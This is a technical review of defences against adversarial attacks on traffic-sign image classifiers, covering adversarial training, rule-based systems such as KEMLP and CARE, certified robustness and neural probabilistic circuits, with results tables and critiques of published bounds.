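These tests cover only the stickers that researchers tried. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) seeks a guarantee instead, and counts a sign as certified only if no patch of a fixed size, whatever its pattern or position, could cause an error. It builds on PatchCleanser, a defence that classifies copies of the picture with different regions masked out, and trains the network to classify these masked copies. On 32 × 32 pictures, the guarantee covers patches of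 5 × 5 pixels, about half the area of Wu and colleagues' larger rectangle.

### Fog, contrast and brightness

Weather and lighting affect far more signs than attackers do, and adversarial training made the networks less accurate under these conditions. The table gives the accuracy of Gürel and colleagues' networks, which were trained on German traffic signs. The first three changes are ordinary image corruptions, not optimised to fool a network. In the last two columns, a white-box attacker chose the worst pattern of fog or striped noise.

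| Training | Fog | Low contrast | Brightness | Adversarial fog | Adversarial stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 57.6% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 57.3% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 63.8% | 42.3% | 78.5% | 55.5% | 73.3% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 59.1% | 32.0% | 78.5% | 50.0% | 76.7% |
| Adversarial, 16/255 | 56.6% | 34.3% | 78.0% | 47.9% | 78.0% |
| Adversarial, 32/255 | 50.9% | 30.5% | 71.3% | 48.7% | 70.4% |
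| DOA, 5 × 5 | 74.0% | 62.2% | 83.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |

The lower clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks explains only part of this. Adversarial training at 4/255 lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on clean signs, but by 12 points in fog and 15 under low contrast. A developer who expects fog more often than attacks would do better with standard training.

Gürel and colleagues tried 15 kinds of corruption and reported the three that lowered the standard network's accuracy by more than ten points. Adversarial training might have helped with some of the other twelve, but the standard network was already fairly accurate on those. Adversarial training helped a great deal against stripes, so it does not do harm under every change outside the L∞ ball.

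*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) offers an explanation based on spatial frequency. Noise has high frequencies because it varies from one pixel to the next, while fog and contrast changes have mostly low frequencies because they vary slowly across the picture. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made a network much more robust to high-frequency changes but less robust to the lowest-frequency ones. Under the most severe contrast change, accuracy fell from 85.7% with standard training to 55.3% with adversarial training. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), the gap between standard and adversarial training grew from 8 points at the mildest contrast level to 30 at the most severe.

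The results for fog and stripes fit this explanation, but nobody has run the frequency analysis on the sign networks, so for signs it remains a conjecture. A simpler mechanism may also contribute. A network trained at 8/255 learns to ignore differences of a few brightness levels, and low contrast can shrink the difference between a digit and its background to about that size.

Training on the kind of change the model will face works better here, as it did for stickers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network that turns dark GTSRB pictures into realistic bright ones. Training on these generated pictures improved accuracy on bright signs by 10 to 20% over baseline methods, which scored about 50%.

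### Why the German networks lost so much clean accuracy

The difference between L∞ attacks and stickers cannot explain why clean accuracy fell to 84.5% at a training budget of 16/255. Several other explanations are possible, and most are still conjectures.

A standard accuracy of 99.38% leaves at most 0.62 points to gain on clean signs, so almost any change will look like a loss. This limit does not predict the size of the loss. LISA-CNN started from 98.69% and lost less than two points at the same training budget.

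Small details might matter more, since some signs differ only in a digit or an arrow, and a large enough perturbation could erase the difference. Eykholt and colleagues suggest something similar for American warning signs, which look alike. They altered only the arrow on a right-turn sign, trying to make the network classify it as "Stop". This worked in 11 of 15 pictures, and in three of the other four the network classified the sign as "Added Lane", another warning sign. Since a stop sign looks nothing like a warning sign, the attack evidently did not depend on resemblance.

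The budgets also seem too small to erase much. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can reduce the difference between a black digit and a white background by at most 16 levels, and one with 32/255 by at most 64. In daylight the difference is often well over 100. Erasing it is more plausible in dark pictures, which GTSRB contains. Gürel and colleagues also chose the 12 signs partly for their diverse appearance. Only three are speed limits, and six have a border that no other sign in the set shares. Counting which signs the trained networks confuse would test the idea directly.

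The network could also be a cause, though its size alone is an unlikely explanation. Small networks often do badly in adversarial training, but GTSRB-CNN has 16.6 million parameters, more than ResNet-18's 11.2 million, according to *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024). LISA-CNN, which lost so little, has 0.7 million. A dated design could still be the cause.

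Pavlitska and colleagues asked whether the usual sign networks are unusually easy to attack. They trained three of these and five general-purpose networks on both datasets, and concluded that the sign networks are significantly more vulnerable. Their evidence is less clear for GTSRB-CNN. They printed attacked stop signs, pinned them to a wall and moved a camera towards them. These are the shares of attacks that produced the attacker's chosen label, first for a subtle pattern and then for a conspicuous one:

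| Network | Trained on LISA | Trained on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% / 100% | 1.7% / 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.0% / 61.0% | 2.7% / 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | 0% / 0% | 0% / 100% |

GTSRB-CNN trained on German signs was hard to fool in this test, whereas Eykholt's stickers had fooled the same design in more than 80% of video frames. The attack and the training data seem to matter at least as much as the network. Pavlitska and colleagues left the five general-purpose networks out of the camera test and trained none of the eight networks adversarially. Their work is a good reason to test defences on newer networks, but it does not show how much clean accuracy those networks would lose through adversarial training.

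One result hints that a newer network would lose less clean accuracy. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong, 2025) studied data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training images so that the network learns the wrong patterns, and used adversarial training as one remedy. A ResNet-18 trained this way on all 43 German classes, with poison of up to 8/255, reached 98.9% on clean signs, one point below standard training on unpoisoned data. GTSRB-CNN lost 5.7 points at 8/255 with only 12 classes. But the experiment tested recovery of clean accuracy from poisoned data, so it does not establish that the ResNet-18 would withstand attacks on the test images.

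The adversarial training may have been too short. Gürel and colleagues retrained for 3,000 batches of 200 images, about 40 passes through the data, but trained the networks in their own defence for 50,000 batches. A clean accuracy of 84.5% on 12 distinctive signs looks more like the result of unfinished training than an unavoidable consequence of robustness. Longer runs would show whether this is right and would take little compute.

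Finally, a few signs may account for much of the loss, as cats and dogs do on CIFAR-10. Gürel and colleagues give averages over the 12 signs and report separate results only for the stop sign, in a version of the experiment that replaced German stop signs with American ones. At a training budget of 32/255, the network recognised 62.5% of unaltered stop signs, compared with 74.7% of all signs in the main experiment. With only 40 stop signs, that difference could be due to chance. The gap is clearer for the 7 × 7 version of DOA, with 57.5% on stop signs and 97.3% overall, which shows that a high average can hide low accuracy on one sign.

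## Traffic signs with logical rules added to the classifier

Gürel and colleagues adversarially trained networks on German traffic signs as baselines for their own defence, the Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline (KEMLP). KEMLP keeps the classifier, called the main model, and adds auxiliary models that detect borders, digits and arrows, with human-written rules connecting these detections to the signs. With a standard main model, KEMLP matched the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 8/255, and its clean accuracy was 4.6 points higher. However, the white-box attacks in that test were computed only on the main model, and a later experiment with a similar system suggests that attacking the detectors too can make a large difference.

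### Permissive and preventative rules

A permissive rule infers a sign from a detector's output, such as "if the picture contains an octagon, it shows a stop sign." A preventative rule is the converse, "if the picture shows a stop sign, it contains an octagon." Both hold here because every stop sign is octagonal and no other sign in the set is. A 50 km/h sign must have a red border, but so must several other signs, so only the preventative rule holds for the border, and the permissive rule has to use the digits.

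KEMLP combines the rules in a factor graph, a probability model in which each satisfied condition raises the probability of an answer. Let o be 1 if the picture shows a stop sign and 0 if it doesn't. Let s₀ be the main model's answer, and let sᵢ and sⱼ be the outputs of the permissive and preventative detectors, also 1 or 0. Then

P(o) ∝ exp( b(o) + w₀·[o = s₀] + Σᵢ wᵢ·[sᵢ ⇒ o] + Σⱼ wⱼ·[o ⇒ sⱼ] )

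Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. The weights w set how much each condition counts, and b(o) accounts for some signs being more common than others. Because there are 12 possible signs rather than a yes-or-no answer, the program returns the most probable sign.

Suppose that stickers on a stop sign make the main model answer "not a stop sign", while separate detectors still find the octagon and the word "STOP". With invented weights and b(o) set to zero, the scores are:

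| Condition | Weight | Score for "stop" | Score for "not stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the main model | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Octagon ⇒ stop | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| "STOP" text ⇒ stop | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stop ⇒ octagon | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The probability of "stop" is e^6.5 / (e^6.5 + e^5.5), or 73%, so the two detectors correct the main model's mistake. Without the text detector, the probability would be 38% and the final classification would still be wrong. The preventative rule adds 3.0 to both scores, so it doesn't affect the result here. It matters when an attacker makes the main model classify a round sign as "stop". "Stop" then violates the rule and loses 3.0 points, more than the 2.5 it gains from the main model.

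### The detectors and their weights

The actual system has 12 permissive and 12 preventative rules, one of each kind for every sign, and 19 models including the main one. It identifies stop signs by their border alone, without a detector for the word "STOP". GrabCut, an older non-neural algorithm, first separates the sign from its background. The program then keeps only the border pixels for the border detectors. For the content detectors, it keeps only the inside of the sign and extracts the outlines of the digits or arrows. Small neural networks classify the results.

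Gürel and colleagues trained permissive detectors with a loss that penalised false alarms heavily, because these detectors do harm when they find an octagon that isn't there. Preventative detectors do harm when they miss a real octagon, so their loss penalised misses.

Setting the rule weights was harder because the main model is right on more than 99% of clean signs. Weights learned from clean data would give the detectors almost no influence. Gürel and colleagues therefore flipped the main model's output at random in a chosen share of the examples used to learn the weights, but left the detectors' outputs unchanged. The resulting weights are suited to defending against attacks that fool the main model but leave the detectors as reliable as before.

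### What the theorems guarantee

Gürel and colleagues also analyse when such a system is guaranteed to beat its main model. They describe each detector by a truth rate α and a false rate ε (unrelated to the perturbation budget ε). For a permissive octagon detector, α is the share of stop signs on which it reports an octagon, and ε is the share of other signs on which it reports one. For a preventative detector, α is the share of other signs on which it reports no octagon, and ε is the share of stop signs on which it misses the octagon.

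The simplest result assumes n detectors of each kind, all with the same α and ε on clean and attacked pictures, and a main model that is always right on clean pictures and always wrong on attacked ones. It also assumes that both answers are equally common and that α is greater than ε. The stated bound on the average of clean and robust accuracy is

accuracy ≥ 1 − exp( −2n(α − ε)² )

With five detectors of each kind, α = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the published formula gives an accuracy of at least 99.3%. But its proof adds up the outputs of 2n detectors and then mistakenly applies an inequality as if there were n. The argument supports an exponent of −n(α − ε)², which lowers the figure to 91.4%. The published formula can also give a wrong bound. With 100 detectors of each kind, α = 0.6 and ε = 0.4, it puts the error at no more than 0.03%, but the actual error is more than 0.1%. The main conclusion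 still holds, because accuracy approaches 100% as n grows.

The bound is of little use for the system that Gürel and colleagues built, because each sign has only one rule of each kind. With n = 1, the corrected bound is 39%, which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The rules for the other signs also help, so the real system should do better. A second theorem gives a condition that guarantees adding rules will improve on the main model. If α and ε are the same as before, the main model fails on every attacked picture, and half of all pictures are attacked, this condition requires at least eight rules of each kind. KEMLP can still help with fewer rules, but the evidence then has to come from experiments.

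Both theorems also assume that the models err independently given the true label and whether the picture carries an attack, which is doubtful for traffic signs. All the detectors depend on GrabCut, so a dark picture that it separates badly can make them all err. If this happened for one picture in ten, accuracy could never exceed 90%, but the bound would still rise towards 100% as the developer added detectors. Two separate networks also examine the stop sign's border, one for each kind of rule, and they are likely to fail on many of the same pictures.

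An attacker can do more damage by searching for a perturbation that makes several detectors fail at once. The detectors' failures may be roughly independent when the attack targets the main model, but there is no reason to expect this when it targets the whole system.

### Comparison with adversarial training

The table compares each main model with and without the rules, on clean signs and under white-box PGD attacks of 8/255 computed on the main model.

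| Main model | Clean, alone | Clean, with rules | 8/255, alone | 8/255, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.38% | 98.28% | 43.13% | 71.76% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 97.94% | 97.89% | 68.85% | 79.58% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 93.72% | 96.79% | 71.76% | 81.58% |
| Adversarial, 16/255 | 84.54% | 94.68% | 71.89% | 85.55% |
| Adversarial, 32/255 | 74.74% | 91.46% | 65.61% | 83.23% |

Adding rules to the standard network raised robust accuracy by 28.6 percentage points, to 71.76%, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. Adversarial training at 8/255 reached the same robust accuracy but classified 177 fewer of the 3,888 clean test signs correctly than the system with rules.

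That comparison overstates the advantage of the rules, because adversarial training at 4/255 gave a much better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than training at 8/255. The network trained at 4/255 is only 0.3 points behind the standard network with rules on clean signs and 2.9 points behind under attack. Under weaker attacks of 4/255, it is ahead, with 87.9% against 85.4%. The rules have a clear advantage only against larger perturbations, such as 16/255, where the standard network with rules scores 48.9% and the adversarially trained network scores 38.7%. The adversarial training may also have been too short, and longer training could narrow the gap.

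Rules and adversarial training complement each other, at least under this attack. Adding rules to the network trained at 8/255 raised its clean accuracy by 3.1 points and its robust accuracy by 9.8. At a training budget of 32/255, where adversarial training had lowered clean accuracy most, the rules recovered 16.7 points. The detectors were not adversarially trained and stay reliable on clean signs, so they can correct many of the mistakes that adversarial training introduced.

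These gains are probably somewhat too high, because Gürel and colleagues tried 11 values for the share of flipped outputs and reported the best one for each kind of test: 0.8 for these attacks, 0.4 for stickers and 0.2 for weather and lighting. A car would need one value for all of them. They also tried a fixed share of 0.5 in 46 tests and report that the rules consistently helped, so the choice of value affects how much the rules help more than whether they help.

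A smaller concern is that the clean and robust figures may come from different settings. Each of the seven main models has the same clean accuracy, to a hundredth of a point, at shares of 0.8 and 0.2, although changing the share should change the weights and therefore at least a few answers.

### Stickers and fog

The rules helped most against stickers. On the 40 stop signs with digitally added stickers, the standard network recognised 2 without rules and 35 with them. Each of the four adversarially trained networks recognised 36 with rules, compared with at most 20 without. The network trained on occlusions with a 5 × 5 rectangle recognised 36 without rules and all 40 with them. Every system with rules also recognised all 40 signs without stickers.

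But these stickers were designed to fool an ordinary classifier. They are on the face of the sign, and the octagon detectors receive only its border, so the attack hardly affects the evidence that the stop-sign rules use. An attacker who knew about the detectors could alter the border instead, as Ji and colleagues' attack already does.

Fog and poor lighting are a fairer test in one respect, since nobody optimises them against any part of the system. Each cell gives accuracy without rules and then with them:

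| Main model | Fog | Low contrast | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% / 78.1% | 57.6% / 72.4% | 85.5% / 89.6% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 59.1% / 67.4% | 32.0% / 66.7% | 78.5% / 85.9% |
| Occlusion training, 5 × 5 | 74.0% / 76.1% | 62.2% / 74.4% | 83.9% / 87.6% |

Adversarial training alone had made the network less accurate under all three conditions, but adding the rules improved accuracy in every case. The gains were largest under low contrast, perhaps because the outlines of digits and borders remain usable when brightness differences shrink. In fog, the rules recovered only part of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The network trained at 8/255 with rules was still nine points less accurate than the standard network without them.

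### Attacks on the main model only

Gürel and colleagues computed their white-box attacks on the main model, then tested the whole system on the altered images. They explain that an ordinary gradient attack cannot be computed through the whole system because some of its steps have no usable derivative. But adaptive attacks have a standard method for handling missing derivatives.

The researchers attacked the whole system indirectly. They had it label the training images, trained a single network to imitate those labels, and computed PGD attacks on this copy. With a standard main model, the system kept 76.2% accuracy against these attacks at 8/255. The researchers take the similar results in the white-box and black-box tests as a sign that gradient masking is not the only source of robustness.

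The copy is a weak substitute for the real system. It learns which label the system gives but may not use the border or the digits in the same way, so its gradients may point towards weaknesses the system doesn't have. Attacks on the copy were less damaging than white-box attacks on the main model alone, which left 71.8% accuracy, though the two tests used different rule weights. A strong attack on the whole system should be at least as damaging as an attack on one component, so 71.8% is best read as an upper bound on robust accuracy.

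Under the distilled attacks, adversarial training at 8/255 without rules had 87.1% accuracy, 11 points more than the standard network with rules. Against perturbations of 32/255, adding rules slightly reduced the accuracy of the networks trained at 16/255 and 32/255. Attacks that transfer from another network are generally weak against adversarially trained models, so we can't tell from these scores which defence is better. But the tie at 71.76% does depend on the choice of attack.

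An adaptive attack could compute gradients by holding GrabCut's outline of the sign fixed and replacing the extraction of digits and arrows with a smooth approximation. It could then directly raise the score of a wrong sign in the factor graph. The attacker would only have to fool enough detectors to change the most probable label. In the stop-sign example, hiding the octagon as well as fooling the main model lowers the probability of "stop" from 73% to 2%, even though the text detector still works.

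An L∞ budget makes such an attack easier because it limits the change to each pixel separately. Altering the border to fool the octagon detectors therefore leaves the full budget available for the digits inside. The objectives conflict only where fooling the main model and fooling a detector require opposite changes to the same pixel. Under an L2 budget, changes to the border would use up part of the total change allowed across the image.

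The detectors have no special protection. Nearly all have the same basic architecture as the main model, which did badly under direct attack after standard training. The detectors might do better because their tasks are simpler and they receive only part of the image. An obvious next step would be to adversarially train the detectors as well as the main model.

### An attack on the detectors in CARE

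*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a successor that can handle many more rules. It also has a main model and detectors, but it combines them in a Markov logic network, which assigns a weight to each rule and allows rules between attributes, such as "an octagon is a polygon". An exact calculation has to cover every combination of true and false statements. For 12 signs and 20 attributes, that can mean up to 2³², or about four billion, combinations.

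CARE approximates the calculation with another neural network, in which every sign and attribute is a node and a link joins any two that appear in the same rule. Training alternates between adjusting this network so that its probabilities fit the rules and the training labels, and adjusting the weights of the rules to fit those probabilities. The system also uses the detectors' confidence instead of a 1 or a 0, so an octagon detected with 99% confidence counts for more than one detected with 60%.

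Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when an attack includes the detectors. They used Word50, a dataset of 50 five-letter words with cluttered backgrounds, in which the main model identifies the word and five detectors identify one letter each. At the lowest of three noise levels used in training, CARE had 81.2% accuracy when PGD attacked only the main model at 8/255, and 44.2% when it attacked the main model and detectors together. At the other two noise levels, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 55.4% and from 63.0% to 45.0%.

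The attack on the main model had therefore greatly overstated robustness, although CARE remained well ahead of the best main model on its own, which had 15.8% accuracy. The combined attack could also have been stronger, because it raised the sum of the separate losses and did not follow gradients through the network that applies the rules. A well-designed attack on the whole system should never be less effective than attacking the main model alone, but at 2/255 the combined attack left 90.2% accuracy instead of 87.0%.

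Zhang and colleagues did not run this combined attack on traffic signs. When only the main model was attacked, CARE had 68.7% accuracy on signs at 8/255, three points more than an ensemble of six networks without rules. It is unclear how much of this would remain under an attack on the detectors. The Word50 results show that the loss can be large, but they can't be used to predict the loss for KEMLP, because its detectors depend on GrabCut and receive only parts of the picture.

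### Certified accuracy with rules

A certificate avoids the problem of choosing the right attack. CARE uses randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that give this answer, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. The noise enters the picture before the main model or any detector receives it, so the guarantee covers the whole system against every attack of that size, including adaptive ones. Because it relies on a sample of noisy copies, it holds with 99.9% confidence for each picture rather than with certainty.

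Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that the system classifies correctly with a guarantee of at least that radius. The main results of Zhang and colleagues on images were:

| Dataset | L2 radius | Best method without rules | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 (50 kinds of animal) | 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Word50 | 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| GTSRB (12 traffic signs) | 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |

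CARE's gains are very large for animals and words but tiny for signs. Across the 13 radii tested on signs, its lead over the best other method was between 0 and 1.4 percentage points. The test used 486 pictures, so the largest lead is about seven pictures. Zhang and colleagues also took the best of nine versions of CARE at each radius but only the best of three for each competing method. The difference on signs could easily be due to chance and this uneven selection.

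Redundancy is one likely reason for the contrast. Any three letters in known positions are enough to identify one of the 50 words, so two of the letter detectors can fail without much harm. Many attributes also help to identify each animal. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of detectors on AwA2, certified accuracy at radius 2.0 was 29.2% with ten, 49.0% with 50 and 61.0% with all of them. With ten, CARE did worse than the best method without rules. Most signs have one attribute that identifies them and a few that they share with others, so they have much less redundancy.

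The rules also had less room to help on signs, where the best method without rules already had 99.4% accuracy at radius zero. On Word50, at the middle noise level, the rules raised accuracy at radius zero from 55.6% to 97.2%, so much of the certified gain came from reading noisy words better.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain on animals comes from the rules, because CARE also trains more than a hundred extra detectors and has information about the animals' attributes. Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the rules by replacing the reasoning network with a simple linear classifier, which reached at most 36.4% at radius 2.0. But their results for the basic version of this classifier are all identical to those for a single network trained on all the tasks at once. One set is probably a copying error, which weakens the comparison.

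CARE's certificates guarantee a minimum accuracy, which KEMLP lacks. Any L∞ perturbation of 4/255 on a 32 × 32 picture has an L2 norm of at most 0.87, and CARE's certified accuracy on signs at radius 0.9 is 63.0%, so no attack of 4/255 could bring its accuracy on these test pictures below that. KEMLP's 85.4% at the same perturbation size is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. But smoothing combined with adversarial training and no rules also has 63.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.9, so the guarantee for signs comes from the smoothing rather than the rules.

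Yang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, certify robustness by bounding how far the Markov logic network's output can move when its inputs change. A limit on each detector's error can then be carried through to the final answer. They use a bound because they prove that computing the largest possible change exactly is #P-hard, which means no efficient method is known. They report that logical reasoning improves certified robustness in five experiments, which their published code, *Sensing Reasoning Pipeline*, lists as road signs, stock news, primates, Word50 and handwritten digits.

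### The cost of writing rules

Someone has to supply the rules and build the detectors. Gürel and colleagues used only 12 of the 43 German signs because covering all of them would have taken a great deal of engineering work. Permissive rules were easy to write for the six signs with a unique border. Many of the 31 signs they left out are red-rimmed triangles that differ only in a small picture. Each would need its own detector for that picture, which is hard to recognise at 32 × 32 pixels.

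The rules also depend on the set of signs. "A red circle with a white bar means no entry" stays true wherever that design is unique, but a permissive rule based only on the border would cause errors if a new sign had the same border. A preventative rule can fail on an ordinary sign if snow or a branch hides part of its outline. The learned weights reduce the errors from occasional exceptions if the training pictures include them.

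Building the rules takes much less work when suitable labels already exist. For AwA2, Zhang and colleagues built 1,562 rules from a published list of 85 attributes for each animal and another 28 from WordNet, a database of relations between words. For traffic signs, they wrote the attributes by hand and got 58 rules for the same 12 signs. Both approaches still need extra computation. KEMLP runs up to 19 models on each picture instead of one, and CARE's certificates for signs require 100,000 noisy copies of every picture.

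## Recognising attributes first: robust neural probabilistic circuits

KEMLP and CARE keep an ordinary classifier and use attribute detectors to correct it. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) describes a system without that classifier. One part recognises attributes such as colour and shape, and another works out the class from those attributes alone. The robust neural probabilistic circuit (RNPC) can still find the right class when an attack has changed one or two attributes, if the classes differ in enough of them. On pictures of digits, RNPC kept more than 80% accuracy under an attack that left its predecessor with less than 40%. On traffic signs, the two systems performed about equally.

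### From image to attributes to class

A concept bottleneck model first predicts properties that people can name, such as "red" or "round", and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. The last step is usually a weighted sum, so a person can see which properties led to the answer.

*Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the neural probabilistic circuit (NPC), the predecessor of RNPC. The NPC groups the properties into attributes with several possible values. German signs have four attributes: colour, shape, symbol and text. Their values allow 3,120 combinations, but each kind of sign uses only one.

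A neural network, the attribute recogniser, gives a probability for every value of every attribute. A probabilistic circuit then relates attributes to classes through a network of sums and products. If people write the rules, each product represents one rule, such as "red, circular, text, 30: speed limit 30", and the final sum weights the rules by how often they occur in the training data. The circuit can also learn its structure from data. Either way, it can compute P(y | a), the probability of class y given a combination a of attribute values. With k attributes, the prediction for an image x is

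P(y | x) = Σₐ P(a₁ | x) · … · P(aₖ | x) · P(y | a)

where the sum covers every possible combination.

This design can lower clean accuracy if the attributes leave out something useful. On the AwA2 animal dataset, the best NPC reached 87.3%, while an ordinary ResNet-34 reached 93.4%. On German traffic signs, both reached 99.94%, so the four attributes contain nearly all the information needed to classify them.

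### Correcting a wrong attribute

The Hamming distance between two combinations is the number of attributes in which they differ. The distance between two classes is the smallest Hamming distance between a combination used by one and a combination used by the other. If d is the smallest distance between any two classes in the task, the radius is

r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The formula comes from error-correcting codes, which Dietterich and Bakiri, in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, applied to classification. Each mistake moves the result one step away from the correct combination. After r mistakes, the correct one is still the nearest.

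Consider three signs with three attributes each:

| Sign | Colour | Shape | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | red | octagon | text |
| Turn right | blue | circle | arrow |
| Priority road | white | diamond | none |

Every pair differs in all three attributes, so d = 3 and r = 1. If an attack on a stop sign makes the recogniser output blue instead of red, the result (blue, octagon, text) is one step from "stop", two from "turn right" and three from "priority road", so the nearest sign is still correct. If the attack also changes the octagon to a circle, (blue, circle, text) is two steps from "stop" but only one from "turn right", so the nearest sign is wrong.

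The recogniser gives probabilities rather than single values, so RNPC adds up the probability around each class. Let V(c) be the combinations that class c uses, and let its neighbourhood N(c) contain those combinations plus any unused ones within r steps of them. The score for class y is

Σ over classes c of [ P(a in N(c) | x) · Σ over a in V(c) of P(y | a) ]

Suppose the attack on the colour lowers the probability of red to 0.1 and raises that of blue to 0.9. The octagon and the text keep 0.95 each, and the circle and the arrow get 0.05 each. In NPC, the true combination then has a weight of only 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 9%. Another 81% goes to (blue, octagon, text), which matches no real sign, so the answer depends on what the circuit happens to compute for that combination. If it gives "turn right" 70% there, "turn right" gets at least 57% overall and NPC is wrong. RNPC counts the 81% towards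 "stop", whose neighbourhood has 91% of the probability, and "turn right" gets 9%.

NPC and RNPC share the same trained recogniser and circuit and differ only in this last calculation. RNPC is also faster, because it queries the circuit only about combinations that some class uses.

### What the bounds prove

Chen and Zhao measure how far an attack shifts the class probabilities by taking half the sum of their absolute changes. They prove that for NPC this shift is at most the sum of the largest shifts an attacker can cause in the individual attributes. The circuit does not appear in the bound because it only takes averages, with weights the attacker cannot change, and averaging cannot enlarge a shift. The weighted sum in an ordinary concept bottleneck model lacks this property because a large weight can magnify a small change.

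The upper limit on the damage an attack can do depends only on the attribute recogniser. Chen and Zhao conclude, less exactly, that robustness itself does. If an attack can completely change even one attribute, the limit is 100% and does not rule out any answer. In their experiments, the strongest attacks reduced accuracy on the attacked attribute to nearly zero.

They also prove a bound for RNPC and compare it with the one for NPC, assuming that the recogniser contains enough random noise to stop an attack from changing the probability of any combination by more than a fraction α of its original value. The bound on the shift is then α for RNPC, and α times half the number of possible combinations for NPC. Five digits give 100,000 combinations, so the bound for NPC is 50,000α and RNPC looks far safer.

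But the limit for NPC is much higher than it needs to be. The probabilities of all combinations add up to 1, so if each changes by at most a fraction α of its value, the changes add up to at most α. The shift is half that total, so NPC's limit can be lowered to α/2, which is below RNPC's. The theorem therefore does not show that RNPC is more robust, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

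### Tests with widely separated classes

Chen and Zhao built four datasets in which the classes are far apart. In MNIST-Add3 and MNIST-Add5, each picture shows three or five handwritten digits, and the class is their sum. CelebA-Syn contains generated faces with eight attributes, such as hair colour and glasses, and GTSRB-Sub contains German traffic signs. The table gives clean accuracy. CBM is a basic concept bottleneck model, and DCR is a version that learns logical rules.

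| Dataset | Distance d | Radius r | CBM | DCR | NPC | RNPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add3 | 3 | 1 | 99.02% | 98.54% | 99.32% | 99.37% |
| MNIST-Add5 | 5 | 2 | 99.37% | 99.21% | 99.40% | 99.51% |
| CelebA-Syn | 4 | 1 | 99.83% | 99.45% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| GTSRB-Sub | 3 | 1 | 99.42% | 99.42% | 99.57% | 99.49% |

RNPC loses almost no clean accuracy on these tasks. For the main robustness test, Chen and Zhao used PGD to attack one attribute at a time. On MNIST-Add5, with an L∞ budget of 0.11 (about 28/255), RNPC's accuracy stayed above 80%, while NPC's fell below 40%. NPC still did better than CBM and DCR. On the face images, NPC and RNPC were about equally robust.

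MNIST-Add5 is a very favourable case because it uses only ten of the 100,000 possible digit combinations. No two of these combinations have the same digit in the same position, so any one digit determines the other four.

Chen and Zhao also varied the radius that RNPC uses on this dataset. Robust accuracy was highest at the true radius of 2, but RNPC was still well ahead of the other models at a radius of zero, where it tolerates no errors, so much of the gain must come from ignoring unused combinations. In the stop-sign example, the exact combination for "stop" has 9% of the probability and the one for "turn right" has 0.2%, so comparing only these two would give the right answer.

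At a radius of 5, every neighbourhood contains all the unused combinations, so the image hardly affects the prediction. Clean and robust accuracy were then both 29.9%, about the same as always answering "26" would achieve, since three of the ten combinations add up to 26. The system's predictions had become stable but useless, as happens in TRADES with a very large β.

The score also has a flaw, because it counts a class once for every combination the class uses. In GTSRB-Sub, the class of warning signs uses 12 combinations and the priority-road class uses one. If the priority-road neighbourhood had 90% of the probability and the warning neighbourhood 10%, priority road would score about 0.9 and warning about 1.2, so RNPC would predict "warning". Dividing each class's score by its number of combinations would fix this. The flaw hardly affects clean images, on which the recogniser is nearly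 certain, but it could matter under attack.

### Weak baselines and small networks

The experiments compared RNPC only with concept models, not with an adversarially trained classifier, so they cannot show whether RNPC is a better defence than ordinary adversarial training.

Outperforming a concept bottleneck model is a fairly low standard, because a bottleneck does not reliably make a classifier robust. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used generated images to compare ordinary classifiers with bottleneck models built on the same network. The bottleneck models withstood attacks on the image generator's random input better, but were more vulnerable to attacks on its settings for individual concepts. The researchers think this explains why Rasheed and colleagues found bottlenecks more robust than ordinary networks while Sinha and colleagues found them fragile.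 Because the attacks changed the generator's inputs, the results do not show how well either model would withstand small changes to pixels.

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) reports that standard bottleneck models are highly vulnerable to attacks on the concept layer. An attacker who can alter only the image cannot attack that layer directly.

Chen and Zhao also used very simple recognisers, with a separate network of two fully connected layers for each attribute, whereas the original NPC used a ResNet-34. Larger recognisers might be harder to attack, which would help NPC as well as RNPC.

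### Attack propagation between attributes

GTSRB-Sub contains 29 of the 43 German signs, merged into four classes: speed limits, warnings, compulsory directions and priority road. A system can get every answer right without telling a speed limit of 30 from one of 120. Even on this easy task, RNPC was no more robust than NPC. Both did better than the other two models under small perturbations, but their advantage shrank as the perturbation budget grew.

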